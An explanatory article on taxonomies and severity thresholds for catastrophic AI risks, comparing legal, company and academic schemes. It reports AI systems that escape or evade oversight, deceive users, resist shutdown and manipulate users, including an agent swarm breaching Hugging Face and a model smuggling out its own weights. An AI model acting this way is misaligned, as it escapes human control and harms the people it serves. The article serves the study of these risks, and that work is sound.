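# How catastrophic risks from advanced AI are classified, from rogue agents to CBRNE weapon misuse

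## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and why classify such risks?

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps somebody cause, severe and widespread harm. Researchers, AI companies and governments sort these risks into taxonomies, or organised sets of categories. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of at least 74 AI risk frameworks. Two worries recur in the frameworks that deal with catastrophe, namely that an AI system escapes human control and that a person uses AI to obtain a weapon capable of mass killing. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) divides doomsday scenarios in nearly the same way, into those where a self-improving AI comes to control people and those where a rogue state or criminals use AI.

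The subject became front-page news in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. His main evidence was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw it as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Some outside analysts interviewed for ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) thought a calamity likely if the industry fails to adopt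 adequate safeguards, while others found the idea vague and far-fetched.

### The basic vocabulary

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. This definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight and can use tools, create files, act on the web and hand parts of a job to other agents. A chatbot normally causes harm through a person who reads its answer and acts on it, but an agent can cause harm directly.

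A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. When a reservoir sits above a town, the water is the hazard. The risk is small if the dam is sound or nobody lives below it, and large if the dam is crumbling and the town is crowded. A risk pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from the hazard to the harm: heavy rain, a blocked spillway, water over the top of the dam, a breach, flooded streets. Engineers map these steps because each one is a place to intervene, for example by clearing the spillway or putting up sirens.

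Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws the same kind of chain for AI and weapons. These weapons are usually called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRNE when explosives are included. In Chin's chain, the hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous substance or organism, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin acknowledges that putting the capability at the start of the chain is a judgement call, because the same biological knowledge serves medical research and becomes dangerous only when a malicious person gets hold of it.

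Four more terms describe how things go wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines most of them. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets a model to help attack a power company. Misalignment occurs when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to include an instinctive bias that the model picked up in training. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, so that changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented it.

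Loss of control is different from misalignment, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Misalignment concerns a system's goals, so a model can be badly misaligned while people are still able to stop it. If such a model runs on a disconnected computer that an engineer can switch off, it is a failure of training but not a loss of control.

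"Systemic risk" means different things in different sources. Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that follow from wide deployment of AI across society, such as disruption of the labour market, which is close to structural risk. In EU law, it means a large-scale risk from the most capable models, including help with weapons.

### What people use the categories for

Developers cannot test for everything, so they first choose which categories of risk to test for. Bengio and colleagues name taxonomies as one of two prominent methods for identifying the risks of general-purpose AI. The lists that matter most in practice are short. According to Chin, the leading AI companies typically base their capability assessments on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the bloc's AI law, names much the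 same risks and adds harmful manipulation. A danger missing from these lists may still get attention, but someone has to make a separate case for considering it.

How a risk is classified also affects what gets blamed and which remedy is chosen. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident that better sensors could prevent. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, a problem better sensors would not have fixed. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering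 cutting the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the common practice of dividing all AI risk into misuse and accidents leaves some risks out. Their example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became so good at processing surveillance data that one state could track, and perhaps destroy, another's missiles and submarines, the second state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost those weapons, even if its aims were purely defensive. A nuclear war could begin this way without anyone misusing an AI system or any AI system malfunctioning, and the fighting itself might not involve AI. An evaluator who checked only for misuse and accidents would find that the surveillance software worked as intended and pass it.

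As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, it remains to be seen whether this particular scenario is plausible, but this type of cause has a possible precedent. On one reading of 1914, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause a war that few had wanted, even though the trains ran exactly as planned. Only a structural category gives analysts a reason to look for risks like these, and it points to treaty negotiators and regulators, rather than engineers and police, as the people to deal with them.

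### Three tests of a taxonomy

There are many schemes for classifying these risks. A reader can judge a scheme mostly by asking whether its categories overlap, whether they cover the full range of risks, and whether different categories call for different actions.

The questions about overlap and coverage are much older than the worry about AI. Howard and Longstaff's 1998 paper, *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, tried to get security professionals to describe attacks in the same words. CTOvision's review of the same name lists among its criteria that categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive and unambiguous. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development*, a paper on information systems, requires every object to have exactly one characteristic on each dimension. Otherwise, two analysts could file the same incident under different categories, and their totals would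 no longer mean the same thing.

Most AI risk schemes fail this test, and in the better ones, the researchers acknowledge it. Shah and colleagues describe their four areas (misuse, misalignment, structural risks, and honest mistakes by an AI system) as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example, which involves both misalignment and misuse, is a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They advise applying the safeguards for both in such cases.

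In a risk classification, a gap is worse than an overlap. An overlap duplicates some work, because a scenario that fits two categories gets two sets of safeguards. But a scenario that fits no category may get no safeguards at all, and nobody notices because it isn't listed as needing them.

AI agents seem to have fallen into a gap of this kind. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) set out 15 categories of risk from AI agents in the workplace and checked how far ten established classifications covered each of them. It found that the older schemes had not been designed for the risks that arise when agents carry out tasks inside an organisation. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compared eight categories with a range of governance frameworks and found a similar pattern. Bias, privacy and security had broad coverage, but only frameworks written specifically for agents covered agents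 well. Both comparisons measure other classifications against their own categories, a method that will always find something missing, but they started from different lists and found the same gap.

The question about action matters most for catastrophic risks, and it can justify a scheme that does badly on the other two. Shah and colleagues separate risks that need different mitigations. A developer guards against misuse by securing the model against theft, restricting who can use it, monitoring for dangerous requests and training the model to refuse them. Guarding against misalignment requires better oversight during training and controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the same division from a company's perspective. The risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them, while the risk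 of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and how well they can see inside it.

Reducing one risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to someone who wants to cause great harm. The two authors think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A classification that grouped both risks together as "unsafe AI" would hide this trade-off from people choosing alignment methods.

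The same test also limits how finely risks should be divided. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which offers guidance to organisations that build applications on language models, recommends a finer distinction only where it supports a different mitigation. It also recommends concentrating on present-day harms, such as a chatbot giving unqualified medical advice, because it argues that existential risk offers little practical guidance today. Whether a taxonomy passes the test, however, depends on who uses it. A focus on present-day harms is sensible for a company with a customer-service bot, but for a laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, it would leave out the risks that only such a laboratory can do much about.

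### Four ways to sort

Most schemes sort risks by cause, capability, outcome, severity or a mix of these. Here is how each basis applies to two scenarios, an attack by a person with AI help and the agent swarm from Amodei's September essay.

| Basis | What it asks | Biological attack with AI help | Agent swarm takes over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who or what brings the harm about? | A person (misuse) | The AI agents (misalignment) |
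| Capability | What must the model be able to do? | Give expert-level help in biology | Hack, and work without supervision |
| Outcome | What kind of damage follows? | Illness and death | Economic damage, loss of services |
| Severity | How much damage? | Anything from a few victims to a pandemic | Hundreds of billions of dollars, by Amodei's estimate |

Sorting risks by cause helps people who must decide whom to stop or what to repair. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This approach is hard to apply because causes are often mixed, or unknown until long after the event, as with the Uber crash.

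AI developers prefer to classify risks by capability because they can measure what a model is able to do before releasing it, but not what people will later do with it. However, a capability is only the first step toward harm, so a high score on a biology test does not show how likely an attack is.

People who record or compensate harm naturally classify risks by outcome. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes several schemes that do this, including one by Shelby and colleagues with five categories of harm, among them interpersonal harm and harm to social systems. It also describes a widely used DeepMind taxonomy whose six groups mix outcomes, such as misinformation and socioeconomic harm, with a cause, malicious use. A fraudster's use of a chatbot to spread false stories therefore falls under both misinformation and malicious use.

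The two most prominent categories of catastrophic risk, "rogue AI" and "CBRNE", overlap because the first is defined by who is acting and the second by the type of weapon. An AI agent that set out on its own initiative to obtain a biological weapon would fall under both. Even a list of only these two categories would therefore contain an overlap, however carefully they were defined.

A risk is catastrophic because of the scale of the harm, whatever its cause. Misuse, for example, ranges from a forged school essay to mass murder. Chin defines existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risks. Sources differ widely on how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but the reason for setting a threshold is fairly clear. Developers can wait for ordinary failures to happen and then fix them. Shah and colleagues limit their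 approach to severe harms because developers have to choose safeguards against these before the first case happens.

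## How much harm makes a risk catastrophic?

California law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while one academic definition sets it at a tenth of the world's population. The thresholds differ partly because philosophers use the term for threats to civilisation, while lawmakers use it to decide when a company must explain itself to the public.

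### Scope and severity

Much of the academic work builds on a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, which means they would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

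Bostrom enlarged the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Its scope categories were personal, local, global, "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or nearly all future generations). Its severity categories were imperceptible, endurable and crushing. "Crushing" covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. Because scope now included future generations, a disaster that kills nobody can still belong in the worst cell if it leaves every later generation with a terrible life.

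The grid has no numbers, but Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave rough thresholds in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars. They deliberately left the range in between vague. A 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, set a much higher threshold: the deaths of roughly a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today), or comparable damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of humanity, which is far above the 2008 threshold but below the 2016 one.

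Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia with no way out. The definition sets no minimum death toll, so a permanent loss of control over AI could be an existential catastrophe even if few people died. The Black Death was not one, although it killed perhaps a tenth of all people alive, because humanity recovered.

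### The numbers in law and company policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the best-known legal threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than one billion dollars in property damage and loss. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evading its developer's control.

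An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators halved it before passage. New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act a few months later. According to the texts published by the New York State Senate, the original bill covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least a billion dollars in damage. The amended version uses California's wording and numbers instead, and excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. New York seems to have halved its threshold more to match California than because it had reconsidered how many deaths make a catastrophe.

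New York's change is recent, so older sources may give the previous figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison published that December, lists a casualty threshold of 100 for New York and 50 for California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

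OpenAI uses two definitions with very different thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which guides decisions about whether a model is too dangerous to release, reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover many smaller harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the EU, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property loss from a single incident.

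OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework on 28 May and described the older policy as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the older policy because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The April 2025 version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model, but the "thousands of people" figure may change in the rewrite.

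### One attack under every definition

Suppose a group uses a frontier model's expert-level help to make and release a chemical weapon. The attack kills 200 people and causes $3 billion in property damage. In Bostrom's grid, it is local in scope and crushing for its victims. The table shows the result under other definitions, listed in rising order of the human toll they require. The last column compares each required toll with California's threshold of 50, taking "thousands" to mean at least 2,000.

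| Definition | People | Money | Does the attack qualify? | Toll relative to California's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | 1 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | 1 |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Yes | 1 |
| RAISE Act, original bill | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Yes | 2 |
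| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No | 40 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | No | 200,000 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | A tenth of humanity killed | Comparable damage | No | Over 16 million |
| Ord | No number | No number | No | None |

The attack reaches four times the legal threshold for casualties and three times the threshold for financial damage, but causes only a tenth of the deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Among the thresholds now used in law and company policy, the highest is 40 times the lowest for casualties, and 200 times the lowest for money if "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion. Bostrom and Ćirković would not count the attack either, since it falls below even the 10,000 deaths and 10 billion dollars they considered too small.

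If the agent swarm from Amodei's September essay caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, it would meet OpenAI's definition even if no one died, but that amount lies in the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left vague.

The definitions also imply very different ratios of money to lives. California's two thresholds work out to 20 million dollars per casualty, OpenAI's to roughly 100 million, and Bostrom and Ćirković's to 1 million. The figures look like round numbers chosen separately, and probably nobody meant to put a price on a life, but the ratio affects which disasters count as catastrophic. The example attack falls short of OpenAI's threshold by a factor of 10 in deaths and by a factor of about 67 in money.

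Small differences in wording can also change the answer. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and severely injuring around 50 more. An AI-assisted attack with that toll would probably meet the threshold in California's SB 53, which counts serious injuries, but it would fall well short of the 50 deaths in OpenAI's governance framework. For financial harm, SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers economic damage in general, so trade lost while a contaminated port was closed would count more clearly towards OpenAI's total.

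### What a low bar and a high bar each cost

Ordinary disasters can cause fifty casualties or cost a billion dollars. The US government counted 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost the country at least a billion dollars, or about one every two weeks. A definition based only on these thresholds would not distinguish catastrophes from ordinary disasters.

The state laws avoid this by also setting conditions on what the AI model did. If the attackers in the example had used the model to plan a bombing with conventional explosives, under their own direction throughout, the bombing would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even with 200 deaths. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

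A large advantage of a low bar is that analysts can learn from past cases, such as the Tokyo attack and the NotPetya malware of 2017, which did about 10 billion dollars of damage by a White House estimate. They can study how such attacks began, which defences failed and how often comparable events occur, and then ask what a capable AI model would have changed.

The higher the threshold for catastrophe, the fewer past events meet it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, but no terrorist group has killed thousands with a chemical or biological weapon, and the NotPetya cyberattack did only about a twentieth of the damage that OpenAI's definition requires. The Black Death is one of very few events in the past thousand years that may have killed a tenth of humanity. Human extinction can have no precedent. Bostrom argues that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of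 safety, because nobody would be left to notice if people had died out. Anyone who studies risks of this size has to rely on models, analogies and expert judgement.

There may not be one right threshold, because a sensible one depends on what happens when a risk meets it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess such risks, publish their methods and report incidents, so a false alarm leads to some paperwork. After the example attack, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it in California, and 72 hours in New York once the act takes effect. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may have to delay a product or build new safeguards first, and a company has more reason to save measures like these for the worst cases. Problems arise when people compare the two thresholds as if they were rival answers to the same question, or when a company tells the public that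 it manages "catastrophic" risks without saying which of its definitions it means.

California has no routine for revisiting its harm threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only those of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers.

### Harm that builds up slowly

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and OpenAI's governance framework all refer to harm from a single incident, but neither state law defines "single incident." The requirement causes no difficulty when one act has slow effects. If somebody releases a pathogen once and people die over the next eight months, the deaths still trace back to one release.

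California's single-incident test works less well when the harm comes from many small acts. An AI agent with no human supervision might, for example, defraud 400,000 people of 5,000 dollars each over two years. The total loss would be 2 billion dollars, twice the legal threshold, and theft by an unsupervised model is on the state's list of relevant conduct. A prosecutor could call the whole scheme one incident, while the developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident that fell far below the threshold. The text of the law supports either reading, so a court would have to choose.

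Some slow harms are not classified as catastrophic risks, however many people they kill. Suppose hospitals across a country adopt a model that is slightly worse at spotting heart disease in women, and 300 more women die over five years than would have otherwise. That is more deaths than in the example attack, but the harm doesn't qualify because it involves no incident, weapon, crime or escape from control.

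Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, count cumulative harm among the intolerable risks. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. The Berkeley group widened it after workshops and written comments, because they judged that the most probable of the insidious risks come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical areas of life. They give large-scale discrimination and unmanaged automation of jobs as examples. Their definition of intolerable risk therefore covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values, whether the cause is an attack, a malfunction or a chain of smaller failures.

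The wider definition is harder to apply. An investigator can count the dead after an explosion, but attributing 300 deaths over five years to a diagnostic model requires a statistical comparison with what would have happened without it, and people will dispute the comparison. "An unwelcome alteration of values" is even harder to establish, because groups often disagree about whether a change in values is unwelcome or progress. A single-incident rule leaves out real harm, but officials can apply it within days.

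### Leaving a margin of safety

The Berkeley proposals grew out of a commitment that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Raman and colleagues set out how companies and governments might do this, though they don't set explicit red lines themselves. They recommend measuring any increase in risk against a suitable baseline and involving people from outside the industry in choosing the thresholds. They also want developers to estimate both the likelihood and severity of each outcome.

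None of the numbers above account for likelihood. A one-in-ten chance of killing 100 people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million both come to 10 expected deaths. Both events meet the legal definitions, but only the larger one meets Bostrom and Ćirković's. SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds to include a margin of safety, mainly because estimates of both the risk and the effect of safeguards are so uncertain. Reservoir operators similarly open the spillway well before the water reaches the top of the dam, because the gauge may read low and the gates take time to move. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters rest on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Tests of a model's capabilities are an imperfect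 substitute. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds before a disaster than exact ones afterwards.

In practice, a margin means acting before the evidence is complete. If the tolerable chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year and the estimate could be ten times too low, the developer should act once the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. OpenAI describes a less numerical version, in which it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a one-off test as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, since better tools may later reveal more.

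Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A wider safety margin reduces the danger of underestimating a model, but it costs money. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. A developer that sets its margin too wide will pay for that extra computing on many models that were never dangerous.

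## How are the risks sorted by cause?

An investigator could blame the Hugging Face breach on the agents that broke in, on OpenAI for leaving them unmonitored, or on whatever pressure led the company to take that risk. Schemes that sort risks by cause differ mainly in how far back they trace a harm. Some count only the last step before it, while others include the decisions and incentives behind that step.

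*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published classifications, shows that writers consistently attribute misuse to people acting on purpose. They agree much less about who or what causes many other risks.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Risks can be divided into misuse and accidents by whether somebody meant to do harm, a division that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019. An accident occurs when an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. A fake video that a political group makes to disrupt an election is misuse, while a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes is an accident. A rogue AI would also count as an accident, however skilfully it acted, because its developers did not intend its behaviour.

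Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident categories both focus on the last link in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then choose measures aimed at that link, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking instead whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If every company in a market is under pressure to cut its testing, replacing one careless engineer changes little. They compared the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

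This structural perspective covers effects in two directions. The first is that AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, as in the nuclear deterrence example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly worry that if AI helps hackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks first and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

Existing pressures can also shape how people build and use AI, as they did when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake. Armed forces face such pressures on a larger scale. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Military planners could therefore know that a system is prone to accidents and still feel compelled to use it. Regulators and courts can change the incentives for every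 company in a country at once, but no authority can do this for rival states.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents, and it works less well as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped write, warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries and overlap with the other two. Almost every decision to build or release a technology has some incentive behind it, so an analyst would have to decide how much incentive makes a risk structural.

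### Who is accountable?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to society by who is accountable for them, using a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI. An analyst answers the questions in order, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
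| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

Five yeses lead to Type 6, state weaponisation.

The flash crash of 2010 is a real example of Type 1. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. No single company created the combination of algorithms that caused the crash.

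Critch and Russell illustrate the next three types with invented stories. In Type 2, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, then accidentally leaks the collection, and people start using it as a source of insults. In Type 3, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending their friends, and a large part of the population gradually becomes anxious and distrustful. In Type 4, employees warn that their company's product may be harming its users, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy.

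Every harm fits somewhere in the tree because each question has only two possible answers. Critch and Russell borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw similar trees to make sure they have considered every way a machine could fail. Critch and Russell acknowledge that completeness guarantees very little by itself. A scheme that sorted harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete but useless.

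A bigger weakness is that the fourth question concerns only what the creators intended, although other people can misuse what they make. Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 includes criminals who take over somebody else's harmless software, such as a program for piloting delivery drones. The people who wrote that program meant no harm, so the tree would put the case under one of the earlier types.

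Rogue AI has no type of its own either, because none of the questions concerns the AI's aims. Critch and Russell use Type 3, for products that turn out worse than their makers expected, to discuss systems that deceive their users or resist being switched off. The lack of a separate type was partly deliberate, because they thought most research on such large risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to draw attention to harms from many systems interacting.

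### Direct and contributing causes

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, look for sources of risk that call for intervention, and they name four:

- Malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm, for example through bioterrorism.
- AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
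- Organisational risks, which are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that develop it.
- Rogue AIs, which pursue goals against human interests and which people may be unable to control.

Malicious use and rogue AIs describe who does the damage. The other two categories, AI races and organizational risks, mostly describe conditions that make malicious use or a rogue AI more likely. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and somebody with malicious intent gets hold of it. In another, hurried researchers mistake improvements in a model's abilities for improvements in its safety, and their company releases a powerful system that it cannot control.

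Direct and contributing causes overlap somewhat, because an organisation's error can also do harm by itself. During a code clean-up at OpenAI, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. The model was supposed to learn to give uplifting answers, but overnight it began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. The mistake caused this directly, without anyone misusing the model.

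In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call all four categories "proximate causes", but that term normally means the last link in a chain and doesn't fit a race well. Their introduction describes the categories better, as "risk sources that warrant intervention", which explains why contributing causes are included. For example, an agreement between competing companies or states could reduce the danger from both malicious users and rogue AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize past efforts to reduce existential risk for focusing on targeted measures, such as technical research on controlling AI. They want broader measures as well, because the risks feed into one another and a society that ignores the smaller ones may "drift into danger".

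Hendrycks and colleagues also have a good reason to separate badly run organisations from races. In 1979 a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Investigations found a procedural failure and poor maintenance. The facility belonged to the state and faced no significant competitive pressure, so ending a race would not have prevented the accident. For races, they recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organisations, they recommend audits, several layers of defence and better information security.

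Because the list mixes the two kinds of cause, the same catastrophe can be counted in more than one category. If malicious users caused six of ten catastrophes, rogue AIs caused the other four, and a race contributed to eight of the ten, adding the category counts would give 18. Adding probabilities estimated for each category would overstate the total risk in the same way. The list works well for finding places to act, but it is a poor basis for calculating the total risk.

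### Which actor has bad intent?

Shah and colleagues sort risks more narrowly, by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The user is the adversary in misuse, and the AI is the adversary in misalignment. Their other two areas have no adversary. Mistakes happen because the real world is complex, and structural risks come from incentives and culture.

This scheme divides the old category of accidents into mistakes and misalignment. Suppose an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout. If the agent did not know that the line needed maintenance, this is a mistake. If it knew that the line would burn out and overloaded it anyway, against its developer's intent, this is misalignment. The blackout is the same in both cases, but ordinary testing is much better at finding ignorance than bad intent, since an AI with its own aims might behave well during tests.

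The DeepMind paper names four areas of risk but covers only misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, standard safety engineering should deal with most mistakes, for example by releasing systems in stages and keeping them out of settings with extreme stakes. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although the paper acknowledges that this is partly because it sets a high bar for severe harm. It describes structural risks as a much bigger category, but says each risk often needs its own solution and many need new norms or institutions. These are reasons for an AI developer to leave structural risks to others, but they apply less to a government, which can create institutions.

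The definition of misuse also has a gap, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. If a military laboratory built an AI weapon and used it as planned, that would not count as misuse, although Critch and Russell include a type for this case.

Bengio and colleagues use three categories to analyse different mechanisms of harm. Malicious use covers crime involving AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, as they use the term, cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

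The 2026 edition puts loss of control in the same category as chatbots that invent facts and write faulty code. In both cases, an AI system does something its developers did not want, but the remedies have little in common, and DeepMind's scheme would usually separate them. The category also fits only some cases of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe that people should have less control over AI. That system would be working as directed. Manipulation is classed as malicious use, but some of the harms in that chapter are unintended, such as psychological dependence on companion apps that developers optimised to keep people engaged.

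The 2026 edition is also narrower than the one before. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. This change followed consultation and was partly meant to complement other work, such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI, so the absence of a risk does not mean it was judged to be small. Competition between developers has no category either, but the chapter on risk management discusses it as a pressure to put speed ahead of safety.

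### One weapons plot under six schemes

Suppose a developer hears that a rival is about to release a new model and cuts its safety testing from six weeks to one. Its testers fail to notice that the model's safeguards are weak. A group gets past the safeguards and uses the model in a plot to make a chemical weapon. The table shows how each scheme would classify the plot and treat the rushed testing.

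| Scheme | Basis for sorting | The plot | The rushed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Whether anyone meant harm | Misuse | No category |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Also the incentives behind people's decisions | Misuse | A structural cause of the misuse |
| Critch and Russell | What the AI's creators expected and intended | Type 3, 4 or 5 | Helps decide the type |
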